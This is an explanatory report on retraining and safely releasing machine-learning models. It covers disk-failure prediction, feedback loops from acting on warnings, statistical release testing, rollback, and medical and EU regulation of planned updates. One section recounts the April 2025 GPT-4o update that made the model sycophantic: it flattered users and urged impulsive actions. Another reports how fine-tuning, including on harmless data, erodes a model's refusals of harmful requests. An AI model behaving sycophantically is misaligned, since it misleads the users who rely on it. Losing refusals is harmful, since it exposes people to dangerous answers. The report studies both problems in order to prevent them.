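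The two versions trained with strong storms forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without them failed to forecast them. Its pressure forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, while pressure in the eye of a Category 5 storm falls below about 970 in these data. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

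The forecasts gave no sign of the error. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, and it predicted the paths of strong storms about equally well. A model that predicts disk faults could likewise pass every test on known faults and still miss a new kind.

The model did better when it had trained on strong storms from another ocean. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, then tested the model on storms from that region. It correctly forecast that every storm would strengthen, and for 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics could not replace the missing ones, even though their pressure was just as low, because they form differently and have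 a different relationship between pressure and wind.

These experiments used one older model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which are better. One of them, FGN, forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the European weather centre's physics-based system, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Its training data included strong storms, so the results do not show what it could predict without examples of them.

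Training on more storms also seems to improve forecasts of strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. On average, its forecasts of the path, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those of leading alternatives made at least a day later.

Evidence from machines also suggests that knowledge transfers unevenly. The model in *FreqCondNorm* reached 82.1% accuracy on one set of bearing faults without training on that set, but only 24.7% on another set of bearings and 9.9% on gearboxes. Accuracy therefore varied widely even between sets of bearings. Pretraining did not always improve accuracy when a few labels were available, either. With 5% or 10% of the labels from the second set of bearings, the pretrained model was slightly less accurate than a simpler network trained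 from scratch, although it was more accurate with few labels on the other two sets.

For a new disk type, the best source of examples is therefore an older type that fails in the same way, even if its normal readings differ. Engineers can also write rules for faults they understand but have never recorded. If a manufacturer gives a maximum safe temperature, a program can warn when a disk exceeds it, even if there are no records of disks failing from overheating.

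Neither approach can predict a fault that leaves no trace in the readings beforehand. The operator can only limit the damage, for example by storing several copies of the data. Backblaze's software largely prevents data loss when a drive fails, so the company can tolerate some unpredicted failures.

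## When acting on a fault warning hides whether it was right

When an operator acts on a fault warning, nobody may learn whether the warning was right. Suppose the disk model flags a drive, so the operator copies its data elsewhere and takes it out of service. The drive might have failed the next day or run for another five years, but the operator's records would be the same either way. This is called an uncertain positive.

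A better model leaves fewer confirmed failures to learn from. In the invented fleet of 100,000 disks, the model flags 67 of the 83 disks that would fail in a month. If the operator removes all 67 in time, only the other 16 fail in service and can be labeled as failures with certainty. The model missed all 16, so they are a poor sample of failures in general.

### Ten machines and two updates

To retrain the model, the operator has to label each flagged machine, and the simplest choice is to label it as faulty. In an invented example, five of ten machines have no errors, and the others have 48, 55, 65, 100 and 100. Only the two with 100 errors are about to fail. A simple model averages the error counts of the faulty machines and of the healthy ones, then flags every machine above the midpoint between the two averages. With true labels, the averages are 100 and 21, so the threshold is 60.5.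 The model flags three machines, including the healthy one with 65 errors.

The operator moves the work off all three and records three faults. Suppose each later month brings ten new machines with the same error counts and the same two real faults. The machine with 65 errors now counts as faulty, which lowers both averages and the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Machines flagged | Real faults among them | True precision (%) |
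|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.5 | 3 | 2 | 67 |
| After one update | 51.5 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| After two updates | 44.0 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

Precision is 100% throughout in the operator's records because every flag is recorded as a fault. With true labels, the threshold would have stayed at 60.5. The errors build up in one direction because breakdowns expose missed faults, but nothing corrects false alarms.

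Labelling flagged machines by what happened after the action causes the opposite error. Suppose 60% of machines with a certain warning sign fail if left alone, but early repair cuts this to 6%, and staff repair any machine with a predicted risk above 50%. The first model predicts 60%, so staff make the repairs. A model retrained on the results predicts 6%, so they stop, and the next model predicts 60% again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated updates can oscillate like this or settle on a score that predicts the risk remaining after people act on it. Their main concern was medicine, where a successful vaccination campaign can make influenza look too mild to justify vaccination.

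*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a feedback loop self-fulfilling if decisions based on a prediction confirm it, and self-negating if they prevent the predicted outcome. Recording every flag as a fault creates a self-fulfilling loop, and recording every successfully repaired machine as healthy creates a self-negating one.

### The Microsoft study

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, measured the damage from counting flags as faults. They used public disk records from Alibaba and Backblaze and server records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and divided each dataset into five periods.

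| Data | Predicted fault | Length of each period | Records per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Disk failure | Two months | Over 8,000 |
| Backblaze | Disk failure | One month | About 16,000 |
| Azure | Server failure | One week | Over 100,000 |

They tested four kinds of neural network that process readings over time: a recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory), a transformer and a temporal convolutional network. They trained each model on the first period, used it to make predictions for the second, and retrained it on newer data before each later period.

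They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 68.6% whether precision is 60% and recall is 80% or the reverse, so it does not reflect any difference in how serious missed faults and false alarms are.

In Azure, average F1 fell 20.8 points, from 78.22% in the second week to 57.46% in the fifth. Ordinary drift could have caused some of this. Li and colleagues also retrained the models on true labels, so we can estimate how much. The table shows the change in F1 from the second period to the fifth, in percentage points.

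| Data | Flags counted as faults | True labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | −20.8 | −5.9 | About 15 |
| Backblaze | −8.3 | +0.9 | About 9 |
| Alibaba | −13.8 | +1.8 | About 16 |

About 6 of the 21 points lost in Azure would have been lost even with perfect labels, because of drift or because the fifth week was harder to predict. The rest of the loss came from the labels. In the disk data, models retrained on true labels did not get worse.

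Li and colleagues attribute a fall of about 9% to uncertain positives, much less than the total fall in Azure. That figure is consistent with an average over the last three periods, since their results for their own method, described below, imply that models retrained on flags scored 8 to 9 points lower in those periods than models retrained on true labels. The gap was wider in Azure and Alibaba by the fifth period because the errors had more time to build up.

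To rule out drift, Li and colleagues argue that the retrained models used the latest data and so should have matched current conditions best. This argument is weak because even the latest data can be out of date. The comparison with true labels is much stronger evidence, because the same kinds of model faced the same periods. However, each dataset provides only one sequence of five periods. Bad labels may also make a model slower to adapt to drift, so their effects cannot be separated exactly.

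Even some of the "true" labels are uncertain. The researchers obtained the Azure labels in an A/B testing environment, but took the Backblaze labels from the company's published records. Backblaze's *Hard Drive SMART Stats* counts a drive as failed if it stops working or if staff replace it because it "has shown evidence of failing soon", so some of the recorded failures are uncertain positives.

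*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) reports that 1,026 (3%) of 31,899 data drives recorded as failed later reappeared in the daily records. The records do not give the reason. Technicians may have tested some drives and put them back into service, or the original failure label may have been temporary. A healthy drive that never returned to service would still count as a failure, so the 3% is not an estimate of all false alarms.

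### Uptake

Uptake, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, trains on each uncertain positive twice, once as a fault and once as a healthy case. The model minimises

L = π × L(fault) + (1 − π) × L(healthy)

L(fault) is the loss on confirmed faults and uncertain positives, all labelled as faults. L(healthy) is the loss on confirmed healthy cases and the same uncertain positives, all labelled as healthy. The weight π is the estimated share of uncertain positives that were real faults. Li and colleagues set π to the model's precision on validation data from the first period, when every outcome was still known.

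If the model gives an uncertain case a failure probability of q, the two labels together contribute

−π log q − (1 − π) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = π. With π = 0.6, training pulls the prediction towards 60%, whereas an ordinary fault label would pull it towards 100%. Confirmed cases then help to separate the uncertain ones. A false alarm that closely resembles known healthy machines will end up with a lower probability.

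The table shows average F1 in per cent over the last three periods and all four kinds of model.

| Data | True labels | Uptake | Best alternative | Uncertain positives discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 49.15 | 45.26 | 40.4 | 36.58 |
| Backblaze | 74.27 | 70.16 | 66.0 | 58.90 |
| Azure | 72.53 | 69.33 | 64.2 | 62.24 |

The figures for the best alternative are calculated from Uptake's reported leads of 4.85, 4.17 and 5.13 points. This alternative is probably plain retraining on flags, which is missing from the paper's main results tables. If so, Uptake recovered roughly 50–60% of the accuracy lost to bad labels.

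It is less clear why Uptake works. In the last month of the Backblaze data, it caught more faults than models retrained on true labels (80% recall versus 71%) but also raised more false alarms (60% precision versus 75%).

Giving faults more weight may partly explain this. The paper's formula averages the loss separately for confirmed faults and confirmed healthy cases, then multiplies the averages by π and 1 − π. With π = 0.6, confirmed faults would count for more than healthy cases, although there was only about one fault for every hundred healthy cases. Li and colleagues report that F1 changed little when they varied π. That makes the method easier to use, but it also suggests that the gain may depend little on a good estimate of the false alarms. A fairer test would give plain retraining the same extra weight on faults.

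### Discarding uncertain cases

Leaving uncertain positives out of training performed worst in all three datasets, although it takes little effort and adds no false labels. Only 19% of the fault labels in the Backblaze data and 61% in the Alibaba data were certain, so this method discarded many faults. Its recall was 44% in the last month of the Backblaze data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models that discarded uncertain cases also trained on all earlier periods, and the old data may have made them less accurate.

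Discarding cases can also bias simpler statistics. When Amer and Long left out the drives that had reappeared after a recorded failure, their estimate of one drive model's relative failure risk fell by 27%. Those drives were 0.2% of the total, but all of them had counted as failures.

### Inspecting what was removed

Neither Uptake nor discarding shows which warnings were right. Testing the machines that operators take out of service is one way to find out.

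*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google diagnoses faulty machines. When monitoring detects a problem, the machine goes offline for many hours of stress tests, which show whether it is healthy. If it is not, a model suggests which of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. Expert labels identifying the faulty part take many months to collect for each type of machine, so the model also learns from records of past repairs, which show the part technicians worked on and whether the machine passed its next test. These records are plentiful but less precise. If technicians replace two parts at once and the machine then passes, the result does not show which part was broken.

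Azure also uses inspection to determine whether some of its uncertain warnings were correct. In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) report a precision of 79.49% for Narya, Azure's system for predicting and handling server failures. They counted a warning as correct if the server failed from the suspected fault, or if Narya prevented the failure and a later diagnosis confirmed the fault.

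A test can find a fault that exists today, but a drive that passes might still have failed within thirty days if left in service. The disk operator could keep flagged drives running in a test rack for that long. With 167 warnings a month, the rack would hold about 167 drives at a time. It would have to imitate their normal workload, because an idle drive may survive when a busy one would not. Klein (2021) explained in the presentation *Facts Figures and Insights from 250000 Hard Drives* that Backblaze already quarantines removed drives until it no longer needs them.

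### Leaving some warnings alone

The most direct evidence comes from not acting on a few warnings, chosen at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. Part of the population, the holdout set, receives no treatment guided by the score, so its outcomes can safely be used to train the next version. A larger holdout set produces a better model but leaves more people without score-guided treatment. The paper gives methods for choosing the size and applies them to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

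Narya tests doing nothing as one of its possible responses, mainly to learn which response works best. In its experiments, it assigns flagged servers to different responses at random, and Levy and colleagues then count interruptions to customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that run on the servers). Once the system has learned which response is best, it keeps trying the others in a small share of cases. The best share was 10% for rules that flagged fewer than 100 servers a day and 5% for rules that flagged more.

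The experiments showed that acting on a warning is not always better than doing nothing. For one warning about slow data transfers, doing nothing seemed slightly better at first than moving the virtual machines, but about two months later moving them became the better choice. Inaction can also be harmful. In April 2020, cascading failures caused 106 interruptions on a single server that Narya had left alone. Results also take time, because Narya observes each server for 10 to 30 days.

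The disk operator would lose less by gathering this evidence if other copies of the data existed. If it took no action on 5% of the 167 monthly warnings, it would learn about 100 outcomes a year. At a precision of 40%, about 40 of those drives would fail. The operator could then estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points and give each of these cases a weight of 20 in training to represent all the warnings.

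The operator should decide which warnings are safe to ignore by the harm a failure would do, not by the model's score. If the operator ignored only low-scoring warnings, they would learn nothing about the precision of high-scoring ones. Even when the operator chooses by harm, the results may not apply to the drives that were too risky to include if their workloads are different.

### Estimating outcomes from existing records

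Operators who cannot ignore any warnings may still have useful records. *Deoxys* (2024), another Microsoft system, recommends responses to unhealthy servers by estimating the effect of past actions from limited observational data. This kind of analysis compares similar machines that received different treatment. If staff have always removed every drive above a certain score, there is nothing to compare. If they based their decisions on something the records leave out, such as an unusual noise, the comparison can be misleading.

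Another option is to weight each uncertain positive by the model's confidence, whereas Uptake gives them all the same weight. This would help if the model's probabilities were accurate, but a confidently wrong model would give the most weight to its worst false alarms. A similar problem arises when a model learns from confirmed positives and unlabelled cases. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noise Negative Sample Self-correction* that mistakes in the labels a program assigns may accumulate during training.

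A small random sample of known outcomes would make weighting safer. Uptake takes π from the first period, but precision can change after that. The disk operator could recalculate π from the 100 or so warnings it leaves alone each year, and check whether disks scored at 80% fail more often than those scored at 40%.

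## Testing an update, releasing it and undoing it

An updated model should replace the one in use only if tests support the change. Training results are not enough because they cover only the data in the update, and the update may harm performance on other data. Operators therefore need a routine for testing each update, releasing it gradually and withdrawing it if necessary.

### From candidate to release

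Suppose the disk operator has trained a new version of its model on drives from a second manufacturer. A careful release goes as follows:

1. The operator tests the new version on a fixed set of cases for each familiar scenario, such as each make of drive already in the fleet. It never trains on these cases.
2. It tests the new scenario on drives from the second manufacturer that it left out of training.
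3. It gives the current model the same cases and compares the two versions' answers one by one.
4. It applies limits chosen before the tests. For example, recall must not have fallen by more than two points on any make of drive.
5. It releases the new version to a small part of the fleet, chosen at random, while the current model handles the rest.
6. It monitors warnings and errors and widens the release in steps.
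7. It keeps the previous version ready and restores it if a measure crosses a preset limit.

A fixed test set still needs maintenance. After the change in drive software, test cases that use the old meaning of the error count would cause correct answers to be scored as wrong. The operator should remove or relabel these cases and score both versions of the model again. Developers who try many candidates on the same test set also need a second set that they rarely use, because the best score on the first will be partly due to luck.

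### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the current model is right on 90% of familiar cases and the update has lowered this to 89%. The operator wants a test that detects such a fall 80% of the time (its power) and gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when accuracy has not changed. If each model answers its own random sample, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

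cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The result is about 14,700 cases per model. A fall to 85% would take only about 680, because the number depends on the square of the difference.

The operator can manage with fewer cases by giving both models the same ones. With separate samples, one model may happen to get more of the hard cases, but with shared cases this cannot happen. Here is an invented result for 1,000 shared cases:

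| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 870 | 30 |
| Current model wrong | 20 | 80 |

The current model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 890. Only the 50 cases where one is right and the other is wrong help to show which is better. The current model is right on 30 of these and the new one on 20. McNemar's test calculates how often 50 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. That happens about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence of a real fall in accuracy. With the same proportions in 4,000 cases, the split would be 120 to 80, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

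If d is the share of cases on which only one model is right, the number of shared cases needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Cases on which only one model is right (%) | Shared cases needed to detect a fall from 90% to 89% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 7,800 |
| 19 | 14,700 |

The last row roughly describes two models that make their errors independently, in which case testing both on the same cases saves nothing. An updated model usually repeats most of its predecessor's errors, so the saving is often large.

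The comparison also shows where the new errors are. If 25 of the 30 newly wrong cases come from one make of drive, the update has probably made the model less accurate on that make, even though overall accuracy has hardly changed.

Accuracy may have fallen even if a test finds no significant drop. In the example with 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. An operator who can accept a loss of one point should release the update only if the interval rules out a larger loss, which this one does not.

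Testing many scenarios makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, a harmless update would fail at least one test 64% of the time. The operator can retest any failed scenario on new cases before rejecting the update.

When testing an update to the disk model, the number of failures matters more than the number of disks. Detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 failures per model if each model is tested on a separate sample. If both models are tested on the same failures and differ on 20% of them, about 160 failures are enough. The invented fleet has 83 failures a month, so collecting 160 would take about two months, provided that the operator knows the true outcome of every warning.

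### What a perfect score proves

Sometimes a model makes no errors at all on a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

as the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. A chatbot that refuses all of 300 harmful test requests could therefore still answer about 1% of such requests. If users sent 10,000 of them a day, that would be 100 unsafe answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

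Tests on small sets of rare faults provide even weaker evidence. If the disk operator has 20 stored examples of an old fault and the new model catches them all, the model could still miss up to 14% of such faults.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent. Ten answers to each of 30 questions provide less evidence than one answer to each of 300 questions. Testing with plainly worded requests also provides little evidence of how the model will respond to people who deliberately disguise what they want.

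### Keeping old cases at a bank

Developers have to repeat the tests after each update, because a later update can undo an earlier repair. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) studied this at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank. They maintain an AI agent that checks the payslips, tax forms and other financial documents people submit with mortgage applications. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with fixed weights and follows more than 100 written procedures, called skills. An update rewrites some of these skills and leaves a readable record of every change for a compliance officer to review.

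The system tests each rewritten set of skills on three categories of case: routine documents, cases where the agent gave answers that the documents did not support, and unusual cases that bank policy does not explicitly cover. Success in every category must be at least 95% of its level at the start of the round. In one run, four of nine rewritten sets failed this check, although each looked better than an existing version on overall success and cost.

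Comparing each version with the one at the start of the round prevents small losses from accumulating within the round. If each version were instead allowed to lose 5% relative to the one before, success could fall to about 60% of its original level after ten versions. Losses might still accumulate between rounds, since each round starts from the latest skills.

The system also stores the cases it has solved and includes a sample of them in later tests, starting with cases that depend on the rewritten skills. If a rewrite breaks 10% of those cases, a random sample of 20 of them has an 88% chance of including at least one broken case, no matter how many cases are stored.

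Shu and colleagues measured the benefit of the store by replaying four consecutive 15-day periods of the bank's feedback, with 210 cases in each. Two versions of the system began with the same skills and received the same feedback, but only one kept its solved cases. Over the four updates, the success rate on earlier cases fell from 0.857 to 0.70 without the store and stayed near 0.84 with it. The final difference was 13.8 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 18). Both versions learned the new cases about equally well.

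On 210 cases that neither version had learned from, the version with the store led by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that the store protected specific old repairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved the agent's general ability. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because the system used some stored cases as guidance when it rewrote the skills.

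Shu and colleagues counted a case as a success if at least one of three attempts was right. If an update reduced the number of correct attempts on a case from three to one, the score would not change, but the difference would matter to a bank that runs the agent once per document.

Evidence for the check on each category is weaker. Removing it lowered the number of successes on the 210 test cases from 160 to 156, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check is also imprecise with so few cases. If 60 of a category's 70 cases succeed at the start, the rule allows that number to fall to 57, but random variation in the agent's answers could easily change it by three.

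More test cases would help, but testing already costs 10 to 100 times as much as the rest of the update process combined, which limits the system to a few hundred. Using the same cases for every version makes differences between versions easier to detect. ESCROW succeeded on 80% of the test cases and AutoSkill, a rival method, on 71%. Their separate confidence intervals overlapped, but McNemar's test, which compares the two methods case by case, gave a probability of only 0.0026 that chance would produce so large a difference.

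### Limited release and the way back

A limited release can reveal problems that stored cases miss, such as a new sensor format. If the disk operator gives the new model 5% of its fleet, or 5,000 disks, only about four will fail in a month, too few to measure recall. But the current model would give about eight warnings for those disks, so 50 from the new model would quickly show that something had changed. Running the new model on live data without acting on its predictions is an even safer first step.

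The operator should choose the disks at random from every make and site. If it released the model to one data centre first, a cooling problem there could look like an effect of the update.

To restore the previous version, the operator needs everything that affected its output, including the weights, any adapters, the program that prepares the inputs and the warning threshold. For a language model, this also includes the prompt and stored notes, since notes written for the new version may cause errors in the old one.

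Developers also need to mark the data collected while a faulty version was in use. Otherwise, uncertain positives from its warnings could carry its errors into the next version.

Restoring the old model also discards whatever the new one learned. If the new version is better on the second manufacturer's drives but worse on those from the first, the operator can use each version for the make it handles better while developers correct the update.

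### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

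A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release:

| Check | Coverage | Result or gap in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trials by expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
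| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No specific test of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no release test for it. The company weighed good scores and favourable user reactions against a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

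A larger A/B test probably would not have prevented the mistake. Part of the new training rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the A/B test also relied partly on these ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well in it however many people took part. Developers could test for sycophancy more directly by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees.

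The ratings were one of several changes, including the use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Developers therefore cannot assume that an update is safe because each part passed a separate test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The old version was therefore back in full use about five days after the release began, but restoring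 it could not undo the advice users had already received.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release even when A/B test results are good, and to try some updates with volunteers first. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, but it concluded afterward that it should not treat any launch as small.

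### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also erase a model's refusals of harmful requests. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, ten examples designed to make the model obedient were enough to do this. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, which is more worrying for ordinary developers.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists studies from 2023 to 2025 that found this with examples from standard instruction datasets. Filters for toxic text are little help because the examples contain nothing toxic. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for school-level mathematics problems. Training on them with an ordinary LoRA adapter substantially weakened the safety of two models, with 2 and 8 billion weights, so confining an update to a small adapter does not make it safe. Training on harmful examples did more damage.

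Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals are fragile. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Other work found that safety depends on a small share of the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal. According to the paper, this explains both why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them. If so, some of the loss of refusals resembles spurious forgetting.

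One way to prevent the loss is to choose the training data more carefully. In 2025, Hsiung and colleagues linked weaker safety in a model to similarity between the fine-tuning data and its safety training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores the risk of each training example, so that developers can look for dangerous ones that a toxicity filter would miss.

Another approach is to restrict how training changes the model. RefusalGuard is designed to preserve the internal patterns involved in refusals. It kept much more of the models' safety during the mathematics training than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive mathematics scores. In a harder test, where a 7-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on harmful examples, the loss in mathematics accuracy was clearer. The model scored 63.5% with RefusalGuard, 72.5% with ordinary LoRA, and 68% and 70% with two other protective methods.

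Developers need to repeat the safety tests after every update, whatever the method, including updates that seem unrelated to safety. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive an unsafe answer. The tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, to catch a model that refuses everything.

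### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

If a manufacturer needed new approval for every update, it would have a strong reason to leave its model frozen. In the United States, makers of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review planned changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance for devices with AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

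- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of ways to reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might describe retraining for new phone cameras, set a minimum recall for both new and old cameras, and assess the risk that accuracy falls on the old ones. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make these updates without a new submission for each.

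The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the company must follow the plan exactly and that any change outside it still needs a new submission. Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A plan to adapt the software to new cameras would therefore not allow the company to use it to diagnose a different disease. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements.

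Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used these plans so far, according to research covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed a document in August 2026 on how regulators could do so, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

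### Planned changes and feedback loops in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A provider must show that such a system meets the act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use, and must repeat this assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives changes to software architecture or intended purpose as examples of what can require a new assessment.

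The act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider decided on it before the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A company could therefore plan regular retraining of a system that ranks job applicants, with stated limits on how its performance may change. The act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A narrow predictive model should be easier to fit into such a plan than a general chatbot, because nobody can list all the ways an update might change a chatbot's answers.

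The act also requires providers to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible, in high-risk systems that continue to learn. In a feedback loop, as the act defines it, biased outputs may influence the input for future operations. The ranking system would create one if it learned only from applicants the company hired on its recommendation. The company would never find out which rejected applicants would have done well, much as the disk operator does not learn which removed drives would have survived.

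A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate.

The EU amended the act in July 2026 but kept its wording on planned changes and feedback loops, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.
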